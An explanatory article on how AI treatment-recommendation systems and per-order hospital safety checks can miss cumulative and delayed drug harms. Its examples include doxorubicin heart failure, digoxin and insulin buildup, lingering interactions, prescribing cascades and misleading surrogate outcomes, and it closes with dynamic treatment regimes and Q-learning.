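# Cumulative and delayed harms in AI systems that recommend treatment

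## How AI systems advise on treatment, and what a safety check sees

A treatment recommendation system is software that proposes a drug, a dose or some other treatment for a particular patient. Most such systems make repeated recommendations for the same patient, such as an insulin rate every hour, a chemotherapy dose every three weeks or a repeat prescription every few months. Hospitals guard against bad prescriptions mainly with per-decision checks, which test one recommendation at a time. These include dose limits, interaction alerts and clinicians' signatures. Such checks can easily miss cumulative harms, which come from the whole course of treatment, and delayed harms, which appear long after the decision that caused them.

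### Kinds of system

The simplest systems are dosing algorithms, which take a few measurements and return a dose. Some apply a fixed formula, and others use reinforcement learning, a family of methods that learn which decisions earn the most total reward over a sequence. In *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 46 studies of reinforcement learning from 2014 to 2024, mostly in hormone disorders such as diabetes, critical care, cancer and behavioural health. Much of this work replaces a fixed dose with one adjusted to the patient's weight, kidney function or symptoms. In one study they describe, people with Parkinson's disease wore sensors that recorded slowness and involuntary movement, and the researchers used the readings to decide when to give medication and how much.

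A more ambitious kind of system learns from hospital records a whole policy, a rule that gives a treatment for each condition a patient may be in. The AI that intensive care units use now mostly predicts. Sabounchi, Kim and Sakhuja point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Personalized Critical Care* that a model may forecast that a patient will probably need a ventilator within six hours and still give no advice on whether to adjust sedation or turn the patient face down. A system that recommends treatment has to estimate what each option would do. Researchers cannot let software try out doses on critically ill people, so almost all of them use offline reinforcement learning, which works only from past records. They have applied it to ventilator settings, to blood sugar after heart surgery, and to fluids and blood-pressure drugs in sepsis, where the AI Clinician is the best-known example.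 Sabounchi and colleagues regard the results so far as hypotheses that still need trials in patients.

Language models are used in this work mostly to read free-text notes. They can extract a patient's other illnesses and goals of care, which the structured record often lacks, and pass them to another model. A doctor or patient can also ask a general-purpose model what to prescribe. In that case, nobody has written the treatment policy down as a rule, and the model's only information about earlier treatment is what the user typed or the attached record contains.

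Software has also begun to prescribe. Utah lets one company's AI write initial prescriptions for acne under staged physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The state's other new pilots include prescription refills (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

### One patient, several decisions

In a hypothetical case, a 68-year-old woman is in intensive care with septic shock, in which an infection drives blood pressure dangerously low. An AI system advises on her treatment every four hours. At noon, it has her age, blood pressure, laboratory results and current drugs, which together are called her state. The possible actions are to give a litre of fluid, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the vessels), both or neither. The system's policy, which links the state to an action,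 selects fluid, and her blood pressure rises. The change from one state to the next is called a transition. It depends partly on chance, because two patients with the same readings can respond differently to the same amount of fluid.

By four o'clock her blood pressure has fallen, and the policy selects fluid again. At eight it selects fluid a third time. Soon after midnight, fluid has leaked into her lungs and she needs a ventilator. Her trajectory is the full sequence of conditions, treatments and outcomes from noon onwards.

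The policy came from a reward, a number that stands in for a good outcome and that the designers choose. Suppose they award 1 point for each four-hour block with her pressure on target and take away 10 if she goes onto a ventilator. Three litres of fluid then earn 1, 1, 1 and −10. Suppose also that a vasopressor at four o'clock would have missed the target for one block but kept her off the ventilator, for 1, 0, 1 and 1. Which action looks better at four depends on the horizon, meaning how far ahead the system counts consequences:

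- One block ahead, fluid wins by 1 to 0.
- Two blocks ahead, fluid still wins, by 2 to 1.
- Three blocks ahead, the vasopressor wins by 2 to −8.

Nothing about the patient or the drugs changes between those lines. Sabounchi and colleagues use much the same case to explain why sequences matter. A fluid bolus now can raise the risk of fluid in the lungs later, which affects the decision to ventilate and, in turn, how long the patient stays sedated. Statisticians have an older name for a plan that accounts for this, a dynamic treatment regime. It is a sequence of decision rules, one per stage of care, each of which uses the patient's history so far.

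### What the usual checks use

In most hospitals a prescriber types orders into a computerised order-entry system, which compares each order with the patient's record and a database of drug rules. In *OntoPharma*, Calvo-Cidoncha, Camacho-Hernando and colleagues (2022) published the rules behind the system they built at the Hospital Clínic of Barcelona, so readers can see exactly what information each check uses.

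The dose check multiplies dose by frequency to get a 24-hour total and compares that with a maximum. If one maximum covers every route, it adds tablets and infusions together. The interaction check looks for listed pairs of drugs for which the patient has overlapping prescriptions. For patients with poor kidney function, the software compares the 24-hour total with a limit based only on the most recent filtration rate, even if the rate has been falling steadily for a week. The allergy check looks for the drug or its class in the patient's allergy history, regardless of dose. Only the allergy check includes drugs prescribed "as needed".

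The Barcelona software runs when a clinician adds a prescription, changes one or asks for advice. A continuing order does not trigger it, even if the patient's kidneys have failed since the order was written. The software also does not repeat an alert that a clinician has ignored. This is a reasonable way to limit alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings because there are too many of them, but it works badly for harm that accumulates, because a slight overdose that is tolerable on day two may not be tolerable on day twelve.

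Before approving a treatment, a doctor can gather far more information than an automated safety check uses, by examining the patient, reading old letters and telephoning the last hospital. In practice, the doctor often sees only one order and one warning on the screen before proceeding. Clinicians in Barcelona accepted 401 of 823 alerts. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* reports that clinicians override up to 90% of interaction alerts. Whether an alert stops a prescription depends heavily on how hard the software makes it to proceed. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54.2%, and reminders about 1%.

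### How order-entry systems score in tests

The standard American test of these checks comes from the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that surveys hospitals on safety and publishes the results. According to its *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025), staff enter 9 to 13 fictitious patients into the hospital's working system, or an exact copy of it, with ages, diagnoses and laboratory values. A prescriber then places mostly dangerous orders for these patients, such as a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin, and writes down any warning and cancels each order before placing the next. The score is the percentage of orders that the system handled correctly. To meet the standard in the group's *Factsheet* (2026), a system must alert prescribers to at least 60% of common, serious errors.

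Scores have risen slowly. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) followed 2,314 hospitals, whose average score rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) puts recent overall scores at about 75%. The newest published figures for separate kinds of error are older than that overall figure. They come from the 2026 paper's own sample and from the 112 hospitals in *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023).

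| Kind of error | Classen and colleagues, 2017–2018 | Co and colleagues, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Single dose too high | 88.2% | 77.6% |
| Daily dose too high | 87.7% | 80.4% |
| Drug interaction | 77.5% | 72.3% |
| No prompt for follow-up blood tests | 32.6% | not measured |
| Total dose over a course too high | not in the test | not in the test |

The hospitals in the right-hand column all used Medi-Span, a drug database whose vendor employs two of the study's authors. With every alert switched on, Medi-Span caught all the dose and interaction errors and scored 94% overall. The hospitals' lower scores are therefore due in large part to how each one configured the product. In 2024, overall scores ranged from 26% to 89% among 16 hospitals that shared the same record system and database.

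Classen and colleagues' ten-year study cites earlier work in which each five-point rise in test score was correlated with about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions. This correlation concerns only the errors the test covers.

The last row of the table matters most here. Leapfrog defines excessive dosing as a single or daily dose above the safe range, and because the prescriber cancels each order before entering the next, doses never build up over days or weeks. A perfect score is therefore no evidence either way about how a hospital's system handles cumulative dose. The category that comes closest to testing for delayed harm covers prompts for later blood tests with drugs such as warfarin, and hospitals got about a third of those orders right.

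Order-entry software can keep a running total of a patient's doses if someone builds that feature. *Leveraging Clinical Informatics Tools to Extract Cumulative Anthracycline Exposure* describes a lifetime dose table that informatics staff at Duke added to the hospital's record system for anthracyclines, a family of chemotherapy drugs that can damage the heart.

### When every order passes

Anthracyclines also show how every recommendation in a course of treatment can pass its safety check while the course still injures the patient. An ordinary dose of doxorubicin is 60 mg per square metre of body surface, which passes a single-dose limit every time. The tenth such dose brings the total to 600 mg per square metre. In a survey of 43 Dutch hospitals, the most common lifetime ceiling was 550 mg per square metre (Ditta, Jongbloed and colleagues, 2026, *Variability in anthracycline dose conversions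 and cardiotoxicity monitoring*). A check without a running total would still pass the tenth dose, because it is the same size as the first.

Three different things can go wrong in this way, and detecting each requires different information. Cumulative harm depends on total exposure, so detecting it requires a record of everything the patient has received, including doses given at other hospitals and doses of related drugs. This harm can happen quickly. The third litre of fluid harmed the woman with septic shock within about twelve hours.

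Delayed harm appears well after the decision that caused it, and a single dose can be enough to cause it. Keeping a running total does not help if the designer does not know that the injury happens. A system that learns from records ending at discharge will count a patient who falls ill a year later as a success. Anthracycline damage is often both cumulative and delayed, since the risk grows with the total dose and heart failure can emerge years or decades later.

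Harm from interactions across time depends on the order and spacing of treatments. The antidepressant fluoxetine stays in the body for weeks after the last tablet, and combining it with a monoamine oxidase inhibitor, an older type of antidepressant, is dangerous. If a doctor stops fluoxetine on Monday and starts the inhibitor on Tuesday, the prescriptions do not overlap, so a check with Barcelona's rule raises no alert. Both doses may be normal and both totals low, so a check would have to compare the dates to detect the danger.

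## Listing the harms that build up or appear late

Anyone who builds a treatment recommendation system, or has to judge one, needs a written list of the harms its advice could cause over a whole course of treatment. Most of the information is already in drug labels and trial reports, but it is scattered. For each drug that the system may recommend, the designer should find out:

- whether harm rises with the total dose over a lifetime
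- how long the drug stays in the body, and which organ removes it
- whether it alters the effect of other drugs, and for how long after the last dose
- which of its side effects a doctor could take for a new disease
- whether trials have linked the reading it improves, such as a blood count, to a longer or healthier life

### Lifetime dose

Doxorubicin leaves the body within days, but the injury to the heart muscle can remain. The US label, reproduced in the public database DrugCentral, gives a final half-life of 20 to 48 hours, the time it takes for the amount in the blood to halve. Doses are usually given 21 days apart, so practically none of one dose is left when the next is given. The label's course for early breast cancer is four doses of 60 mg per square metre, a total of 240 mg per square metre. Patients with advanced cancer may continue for longer, and at the same dose their total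 reaches 300 mg per square metre in the fifth cycle.

*Congestive Heart Failure in Patients Treated with Doxorubicin* (Swain, Whaley and Ewer, 2003) estimated the risk of heart failure at each total dose, using data from 630 patients in three trials. All the patients received 50 mg of doxorubicin per square metre every three weeks. The table shows these results beside those of an earlier analysis by Von Hoff and colleagues.

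| Total dose (mg per square metre) | Cycle that reaches it at 60 mg | Heart failure, 1979 estimate | Heart failure, 2003 estimate | Patients still at risk in 2003 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5th | not given | 1.7% | 388 |
| 400 | 7th | 3% | 4.7% | 131 |
| 500 | 9th | not given | 15.7% | 71 |
| 550 | 10th | 7% | 26.0% | 41 |
| 700 | 12th | 18% | 48.0% | 7 |

Only 32 of the 630 patients (5.1%) developed heart failure, because most stopped treatment well before a total dose of 500. To estimate the risk at higher doses, Swain and colleagues plotted a survival curve against total dose instead of time. Up to 500, an estimated 84.3% of patients were free of heart failure. At 550, 41 patients counted as at risk, and five of them developed it. Multiplying 84.3% by 36/41 gives 74% free of heart failure, or a risk of 26%. With one fewer case, the estimated risk would have been 24%. The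 48% estimate at 700 depends on so few patients that a designer should read it only as "very high".

Newer trials look much more reassuring, but this may partly reflect protective drugs and short follow-up. Jones, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Evaluation of Doxorubicin Cardiotoxicity in Patients with Advanced Soft-tissue Sarcoma*, followed 504 patients who could receive up to eight doses of 75 mg per square metre. Serious cardiac dysfunction occurred in 2% of those whose total dose stayed below 450 mg per square metre, 3% of those between 450 and 600, and 1.1% of those at 600 or more. In the highest-dose group, 90% of patients also received dexrazoxane, a drug that protects the heart, compared with 39% in the lowest-dose group. The median follow-up for heart problems was only 28 weeks.

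This is confounding, a distortion that arises when something influences both the treatment and the outcome. A system trained on these patients' records without a field for dexrazoxane could treat the dose of doxorubicin as nearly irrelevant. Even with dexrazoxane, heart scans in the trial showed some effect of dose. Pumping function deteriorated in 40.5% of the lowest-dose group and 56.2% of the highest-dose group.

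A better comparison with Swain's patients comes from a sarcoma trial that prohibited dexrazoxane. *Dexrazoxane makes doxorubicin-induced heart failure a rare event in sarcoma patients* reports a heart failure rate of 5.4% in that trial at total doses of 360 to 450, close to Swain's 4.7% at 400. The older curve therefore still seems right for patients not given dexrazoxane at moderate total doses. The same 2025 review reports that heart failure was rare above 600 in trials that gave dexrazoxane early. The modern cohorts cannot show whether the curve's steep upper end is right, since nearly everyone in them who reaches those doses takes dexrazoxane.

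At lower cumulative doses, the evidence on whether risk rises with dose is mixed. *Association of Anthracycline With Heart Failure in Patients Treated for Breast Cancer* (Larsen, Garcia Arango and colleagues, 2023) compared 812 cancer patients in one Minnesota county with 1,384 matched neighbours. Anthracyclines roughly tripled the risk of heart failure, with no clear difference between patients who had less than 180 mg per square metre and those who had more than 250. But the estimate for the higher-dose group ranged from half to nearly three times the risk in the lower-dose group, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of dose.

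A Danish lymphoma cohort suggests that the risk of heart failure rises with the number of anthracycline cycles. *Late Cardiological Sequelae and Long-Term Monitoring in Classical Hodgkin Lymphoma* reports that the hazard was 5 times that of patients without anthracyclines after three to five cycles, and 13 times after more than six, though the confidence intervals are wide. A cumulative dose below the official ceiling therefore does not justify recording the risk as zero.

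How early doctors find the harm depends on how they look for it. In *Early detection of anthracycline cardiotoxicity and improvement with heart failure therapy* (2015), researchers scanned the hearts of 2,625 patients every three months during chemotherapy and for a year afterwards, then less often. Heart function fell below the study's threshold in 9% of patients, at a median of 3.5 months after the last dose, and 98% of those cases came within the first year. Larsen and colleagues instead counted diagnosed heart failure, which affected 1.8% of anthracycline patients after one year and 14.7% after 25, compared with 0.1% and 9.0% of their neighbours. In Swain's trials, 21 of the 32 patients with heart failure developed it only after they had left the study.

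Early detection matters because the damage is partly reversible. In the 2015 study, doctors started heart failure drugs as soon as the scan crossed the threshold. Of the affected patients, 11% recovered fully and 71% partly. *Cardiotoxicity, survival, and dexrazoxane use in patients with soft tissue sarcoma* (Vitfell-Rasmussen, Aggerholm-Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) reports only seven affected patients among 106, and two of them recovered and then declined again.

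Scans are an imperfect warning of heart failure, though. They measure the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. Two thirds of Swain's heart failure patients never had the 30-point fall that cardiologists then treated as the danger sign, and many patients with similar falls stayed well.

Scans are also missing for some of the patients who are most important to study. In the Danish sarcoma cohort, 21 of the 106 patients had no scan after treatment began, mostly because their cancer had progressed or they were too ill. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, warn that restricting a study to people who had follow-up imaging, or who finished all their treatment cycles, introduces selection bias.

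The record needs to include the patient's age, dosing schedule and other heart-damaging treatments as well as the running total. In Swain's study, patients over 65 had about three times younger patients' hazard of heart failure once the total passed 400 mg per square metre. Von Hoff and colleagues found less heart failure with weekly doses than with larger doses every three weeks, so the same total can carry different risks. According to the label, other heart-damaging treatments raise the risk. The label also warns of a second delayed harm, leukaemia caused by the chemotherapy, which heart scans cannot detect.

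### Doses that overlap

Many drugs accumulate in a plainer sense, because the next dose arrives before the last one has gone. The size of the effect follows from two numbers, the interval between doses and the half-life. Suppose the body removes a constant fraction of the drug each hour. After one interval, the fraction left is

r = 2^(−interval/half-life).

Just after the second dose the body holds 1 + r doses, just after the third 1 + r + r², and so on. If treatment continues, the sum approaches

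1/(1 − r) = 1/(1 − 2^(−interval/half-life)).

For a drug with a half-life of 48 hours taken once a day, r is 2^(−24/48), or about 0.71, and the ratio is 1/(1 − 0.71), or about 3.4. The amount in the patient's body eventually reaches 3.4 times the amount present after the first tablet. Most of the rise comes early. The body holds 1.7 doses after the second tablet, 2.2 after the third and 2.8 after the fifth, and the total then approaches 3.4 over the following week or so.

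Digoxin, a heart drug, has a narrow margin between a useful level and a poisonous one. When the kidneys fail, its half-life can stretch to about five days. On the same daily tablet, the amount in the body then builds up over several weeks to 7.7 times a single dose, more than double the buildup in people with healthy kidneys. A doctor who checks the patient three days after the kidneys fail will find a level that looks tolerable but is still rising.

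Doctors use drug accumulation deliberately, often aiming for a steady level several times the level after the first dose. Harm occurs when a system estimates the effect of the tenth dose from that of the first, or keeps the same dose after the patient's kidney function has declined.

The formula assumes a fixed half-life, which the epilepsy drug phenytoin does not have. The liver enzymes that break phenytoin down become saturated at ordinary doses, so a small dose increase can raise its level steeply. The formula also does not cover damage that outlasts the drug. Doxorubicin, with a 48-hour half-life and 21 days between doses, has a ratio of 1.0007, so a model that tracked only its concentration in the blood would treat every cycle as the first and miss damage left by earlier cycles.

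Overlapping doses of insulin can do harm within an afternoon. Rapid-acting insulin injected under the skin keeps lowering blood sugar for roughly four hours. Suppose a system recommends 4 units at noon because the patient's blood sugar is high. At one o'clock it is still high because the insulin has barely begun to work, so the system recommends another 4 units, and it does the same at two.

If the effect of each injection fades evenly over four hours, the first has 2 units still to act, the second has 3 and the third has all 4. The patient has 9 units of active insulin, although no single recommendation exceeded 4, and may have dangerously low blood sugar by three or four o'clock. Insulin pumps guard against this by subtracting the "insulin on board" from each suggested dose. To do the same, a recommendation system must include the times and sizes of recent doses in its state, along with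 the latest sugar reading. The litres of fluid in the septic shock example need to be tracked in a similar way.

### Interactions that outlast a prescription

Some drugs make the liver produce more of the enzymes that break down other drugs, an effect called induction. The liver takes time to build up the extra enzymes and to lose them. Rifampicin, a tuberculosis antibiotic, induces the enzymes that break down warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Over a week or two, warfarin's effect weakens, and the doctor raises the dose, sometimes severalfold, until the clotting tests are back in range.

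The danger is greater when the tuberculosis treatment ends. Rifampicin is gone within a day or two, but the surplus enzyme fades more slowly. If half of it disappears every three days, a quarter is left after six days and a sixteenth after twelve. During that time the large warfarin dose, still unchanged, becomes an overdose, and the patient may bleed. An interaction check would miss this because the prescriptions no longer overlap. A system would need to recognise that ending a prescription can cause harm, and schedule extra clotting tests for the weeks afterwards.

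Other drugs interact for a long time because they stay in the body. Fluoxetine breaks down into an active product with a half-life of 4 to 16 days, and the US label requires at least five weeks between the last tablet and the first dose of a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. After five weeks, less than 1% of the product remains if its half-life is 4 days, but about a fifth remains if it is 16 days. A fixed waiting period, though easy to program, therefore protects some patients better than others.

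Amiodarone, which treats disturbances of heart rhythm, has an average half-life of about 58 days after long use, and it slows the breakdown of warfarin. A patient who stopped taking it two months ago still has about half of the drug in their body. A system given only current prescriptions may recommend an ordinary starting dose of warfarin, which is too strong for this patient. Even after the dose is corrected, it will gradually become too weak as the remaining amiodarone leaves the body. The record therefore has to list stopped drugs, with the date of the last dose, for as long as they can still act.

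Immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release a brake on the immune system, can lead it to injure healthy organs months after the last infusion. Even a correct estimate of the drug remaining in the body is not enough to account for this delayed harm. Zhao and colleagues want researchers to define the follow-up for such injuries before building a model, and to treat restarting the drug after an injury as a separate strategy with its own risks.

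### Side effects mistaken for new diseases

In 1995 the geriatricians Paula Rochon and Jerry Gurwitz used the term "prescribing cascade" for what happens when a doctor mistakes a drug's side effect for a new illness and prescribes a second drug to treat it. In one common example, the blood-pressure drug diltiazem causes swollen ankles, and the doctor prescribes furosemide, which makes the patient pass more urine. The swelling comes mainly from widened small blood vessels rather than excess fluid in the body, so furosemide does little for it and can leave the patient dehydrated.

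Cascades can run for several steps and even lead back to a drug the patient already takes. *Reducing prescribing cascades* describes possible cascades in a single patient's drug list. Venlafaxine, an antidepressant, can upset the stomach, so a doctor may add pantoprazole to reduce acid. Pantoprazole can impair iron absorption, so the patient gets an iron supplement. Iron can cause nausea and indigestion, which doctors usually treat with more pantoprazole. Venlafaxine can also disturb sleep. A doctor might add mirtazapine for that, but it can slow the emptying of the stomach, which gives another reason to prescribe pantoprazole.

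Each prescription in such a chain treats a real complaint at an ordinary dose, and usually no listed interaction rules it out. A system that learns from past prescribing is likely to copy the pattern. If most patients with swollen ankles in the records received furosemide, the system will associate the two unless its state includes the drugs each patient started in the weeks before the swelling.

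Researchers do not entirely agree on what counts as a prescribing cascade. Rochon and Gurwitz meant cases in which a doctor mistakes a side effect for a new condition, whereas *Research on prescribing cascades* also includes cases in which the doctor recognises the side effect and knowingly treats it. The wider definition is more useful for a harm list because the patient has the burden of the second drug in either case. But it also includes sound decisions, such as prescribing an anti-sickness tablet with chemotherapy. If a system flagged every drug prescribed for a side effect as an error, doctors would soon dismiss its alerts, as they already do with some others.

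The order in which prescriptions start is the main clue to a prescribing cascade. *Appropriateness over Numbers* points out that this order has to be checked by drug class, not by individual drug. Anti-inflammatory painkillers, for example, can raise blood pressure, and a single hospital's drug list may contain about twenty of them and more than forty drugs for high blood pressure, so rules for individual pairs would need over 800 entries for this cascade alone. *Prescribing Cascade as a Therapeutic Error* collects clinically important cascades from two published lists for older adults, and software could search for those sequences.

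Some cascades never appear in prescription records. A patient whose dementia drug upsets their stomach may buy an over-the-counter remedy. The same family of drugs can slow the heart enough that the patient needs a pacemaker, and no dispensing database will link the pacemaker to the drug.

The people involved may not connect them either. *Patient and provider perspectives on the development and resolution of prescribing cascades* reports interviews with eight patients, a family caregiver and five clinicians about possible cascades at a geriatric day hospital. The interviewees differed in how much they knew about the drugs and how accountable they felt for decisions about them, and they could not always get the relevant information. A system could make that information easier to get, provided that someone records why each drug was started.

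### Better readings, worse outcomes

The mechanisms described so far leave some detectable sign in the patient. The hardest harms to list come from treatments that improve the reading doctors are watching, when that reading is a surrogate outcome, a quick measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters.

The classic case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in the late 1980s. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs reliably suppress those beats, and many doctors assumed that doing so would save lives. The investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 (75%) had their extra beats suppressed, which meant the treatment had worked by the measure doctors were using. These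 patients were then randomly assigned to continue the drug or take a placebo.

After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. Disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were meant to prevent, caused 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. A learning system rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have chosen these drugs.

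Closer monitoring of individual patients would not have helped much. Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were equally common in the treatment and placebo groups, so milder problems gave no warning. Comparing the number of deaths in the two groups revealed the harm.

The patients in the trial had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since extended the finding to heart conditions that the trial never examined. An entry in a harm list should therefore state the population along with the drug, so that a sound warning for one group does not become a reason to withhold treatment from another.

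Kidney medicine learned much the same lesson over a longer period. Failing kidneys make too little erythropoietin, the hormone that stimulates the production of red blood cells, and patients become anaemic. Manufactured versions of the hormone raise haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in the blood. Patients with higher haemoglobin tended to live longer, which made a normal level look like the obvious target. Four large trials tested it:

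- The Normal Hematocrit trial (1998) followed 1,233 dialysis patients with heart disease. There were 183 deaths in the group treated towards a normal red-cell level and 150 in the group with a lower target, and the investigators stopped early.
- In CHOIR (2006), with 1,432 patients not yet on dialysis, 125 of those with a haemoglobin target of 13.5 g per decilitre died or had a heart attack, stroke or hospital stay for heart failure. With a target of 11.3 the number was 97.
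- CREATE (2006) found no cardiovascular benefit from a normal target in 603 patients.
- In TREAT (2009), which enrolled 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease, 101 of those treated towards 13 g per decilitre had a stroke, against 53 on placebo. Deaths and cardiovascular events taken together hardly differed.

It is still unclear whether the harm came from the high haemoglobin or from the large doses needed to reach it. In later analyses of CHOIR, patients who received high doses and still missed the target did especially badly, though they may have been sicker to begin with. Either way, the finding should worry designers of dosing algorithms, because a rule that raises the dose whenever the reading is below target gives the most drug to the patients who respond to it least.

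Researchers are now training systems on targets of this kind in the same patients. *Chronic Kidney Disease-Mineral and Bone Disorder Management in 4D* (Thompson, Tashman and Scialla, 2025) describes how doctors treat disturbed calcium, phosphorus and parathyroid hormone in people on dialysis. One type of drug lowers the hormone but also calcium. Doctors may then add active vitamin D, which restores calcium but raises phosphorus, and a third drug to bind the phosphorus. This resembles a prescribing cascade, except that everyone involved knows what each drug is for.

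Gaweda, Brier and Lederer trained a reinforcement learning system on simulated patients to keep all three readings in range. It did so faster and more accurately than a system that copied simulated expert decisions, and it used more vitamin D and fewer of the other drugs. Thompson and colleagues write that this suggests such a shift could improve patients' prognosis. That inference goes too far, because the simulation measured only how well the system reached its laboratory targets. Such measures may be a poor guide to survival. In CAST, drugs that suppressed abnormal heart rhythms increased deaths.

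Surrogates are not always misleading, and Thompson's own group has some evidence in favour of using the hormone level as one. In past records, dialysis patients whose doctors increased treatment promptly after a moderately raised hormone result had fewer deaths and cardiovascular problems than those whose doctors waited. The comparison covers only the first increase, and prompt doctors may differ from others in ways the records don't show. Randomised trials that might have settled this lost so many patients to dropout and switching that several were inconclusive. Until better trials exist, a designer can use the hormone level to guide doses, but should list its link to survival as unproven.

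### The harm table

A finished list has a row for each drug or combination that the system can recommend. The rows below use the examples above.

| Harm | Exposure to track | Delay | Reversible? | Record needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure from doxorubicin | Lifetime total of all anthracyclines, with schedule, age, dexrazoxane and other heart-damaging treatment | Months on scans; up to decades for symptoms | Often partly, if treated early | Treatment history from every hospital; heart scans and diagnoses for years afterwards |
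| Digoxin poisoning as kidneys fail | Amount still in the body, from dose times and current half-life | Days to weeks | Usually, once the drug clears, if the patient survives | Doses actually taken; repeated kidney tests and drug levels |
| Low blood sugar from overlapping insulin | Insulin still active | Hours | Yes if treated quickly; severe episodes can injure the brain or kill | Time and size of each dose; meals; sugar readings |
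| Bleeding on warfarin after rifampicin stops | Dates when rifampicin started and stopped; warfarin dose | One to several weeks after stopping | The enzyme change is; a major bleed may not be | Stopped drugs; clotting tests for several weeks |
| Interaction with a drug that persists, such as fluoxetine or amiodarone | Date of last dose and half-life | Weeks to months after stopping | Depends on the injury | Stopped drugs, kept visible until they have cleared |
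| Prescribing cascade | Order in which drug classes and symptoms appear | Days to months | Often, if the first drug can be stopped | Start dates and reasons for each drug; pharmacy purchases; devices |
| Death on a drug that improves heart rhythm readings | Use of the drug, in patients like those in CAST | Months | No | Deaths after discharge, with a comparison group |
| Stroke or heart attack from chasing a haemoglobin target | Target, dose and response to the dose | Months to years | Often not | Hospital admissions and deaths over several years, with a comparison group |

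## Planning a whole course of treatment instead of single steps

A harm table lists what a system has to track, but choosing today's treatment also requires considering how it will change what is possible next month. The theory of dynamic treatment regimes, which statisticians have developed since the 1980s, addresses this kind of choice. Reinforcement learning systems for hospitals use much of the same mathematics and rely on the same assumptions.

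### What a regime is

Formally, a regime for K decision points is a list of rules d₁, d₂, …, d_K. Rule d_j takes the patient's history up to point j, meaning all measurements and earlier treatments, and returns one of the treatments allowed there. Wang and Tom (2025), in *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, define the optimal regime as the one that maximises

E[Y(d)],

where Y(d) is the final outcome a patient would have under regime d, and E is the average over the whole population. Because this is an average, an optimal regime can still injure some patients badly.

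*Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) gives a simple example from Fast Track, a programme for children with behavioural problems. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning. Families scoring 8 or less received 16 home visits the next semester, those scoring 9 to 16 received 8, and the rest received 4. The team did not give every family 16 visits because it feared that too many would make families dependent or drive them away.

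The Fast Track rule is dynamic because the number of visits depends on the family's condition, whereas a static regime fixes the schedule in advance. Even with static regimes, 60 monthly decisions about whether to treat produce 2⁶⁰ possible schedules, about a billion billion. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) points out that the best strategy for a drug will almost always be dynamic, because doctors have to stop the drug when toxicity develops.

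### Working backwards from the last decision

Suppose patients start on drug A or drug B, and those who do not recover then take drug C or drug D.

| First drug | Recover on it | Of the rest, recover on C | Of the rest, recover on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| B | 50% | 30% | 60% |

Drug A looks better at the first step. To find the best regime, start with the last decision. After A fails, the best choice is C, which rescues 20%. After B fails, it is D, which rescues 60%. With those choices settled, the first decision is simple arithmetic:

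- Starting with A: 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68
- Starting with B: 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80

The best regime is therefore B, followed by D if B fails. This method is backward induction. For any number of stages, it uses two functions of the history h and the treatment a:

Q_j(h, a) = the average outcome of giving a at stage j and choosing the best treatment at every later stage

V_j(h) = the largest Q_j(h, a) over the treatments allowed at stage j

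At the last stage, Q is the average final outcome for patients with that history and treatment. At each earlier stage, Q_j(h, a) is the average of V_{j+1} over the histories that could follow. In the example, Q₁ is 0.68 for A and 0.80 for B.

An ordinary trial could easily lead researchers to choose the wrong first drug here. If C is the usual second drug and everyone whose first drug fails receives it, A leads by 68% to 65%. Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, warns that the first treatment that works best when followed by standard care may not be the best one to start a planned sequence. One reason is that an early treatment can prepare the patient for a later one. For instance, people with alcohol dependence who begin with talking therapy may learn how to use counselling and so benefit more from it later.

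### Q-learning

A designer usually has patients' records and no table of true recovery rates. Q-learning estimates the Q functions from data, beginning with the last stage. With two stages, the steps are:

1. Among patients who reached the second decision, fit a model that predicts the final outcome from their history and second treatment.
2. For each of these patients, predict the outcome under every available second treatment and keep the highest prediction.
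3. Put that prediction in place of the patient's actual outcome. Patients who recovered on the first drug keep their actual outcome.
4. Fit a second model that predicts this new number from the starting history and the first treatment. The first rule chooses whichever treatment has the highest prediction.

For example, a patient might start on B, not recover, take C and stay ill. Her actual outcome is 0, but step 3 replaces it with 0.6 because D would have given her a 60% chance of recovery, so the poor second choice does not lower the first-stage model's estimate for drug B.

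Step 3 also carries errors about later treatments back into the totals for earlier ones. If only five patients in the records took D after B, and four happened to recover, the estimated rescue rate is 80% and B's total rises from 0.80 to 0.90. Because the method always keeps the highest prediction, it tends to favour treatments whose estimated results are too high by chance.

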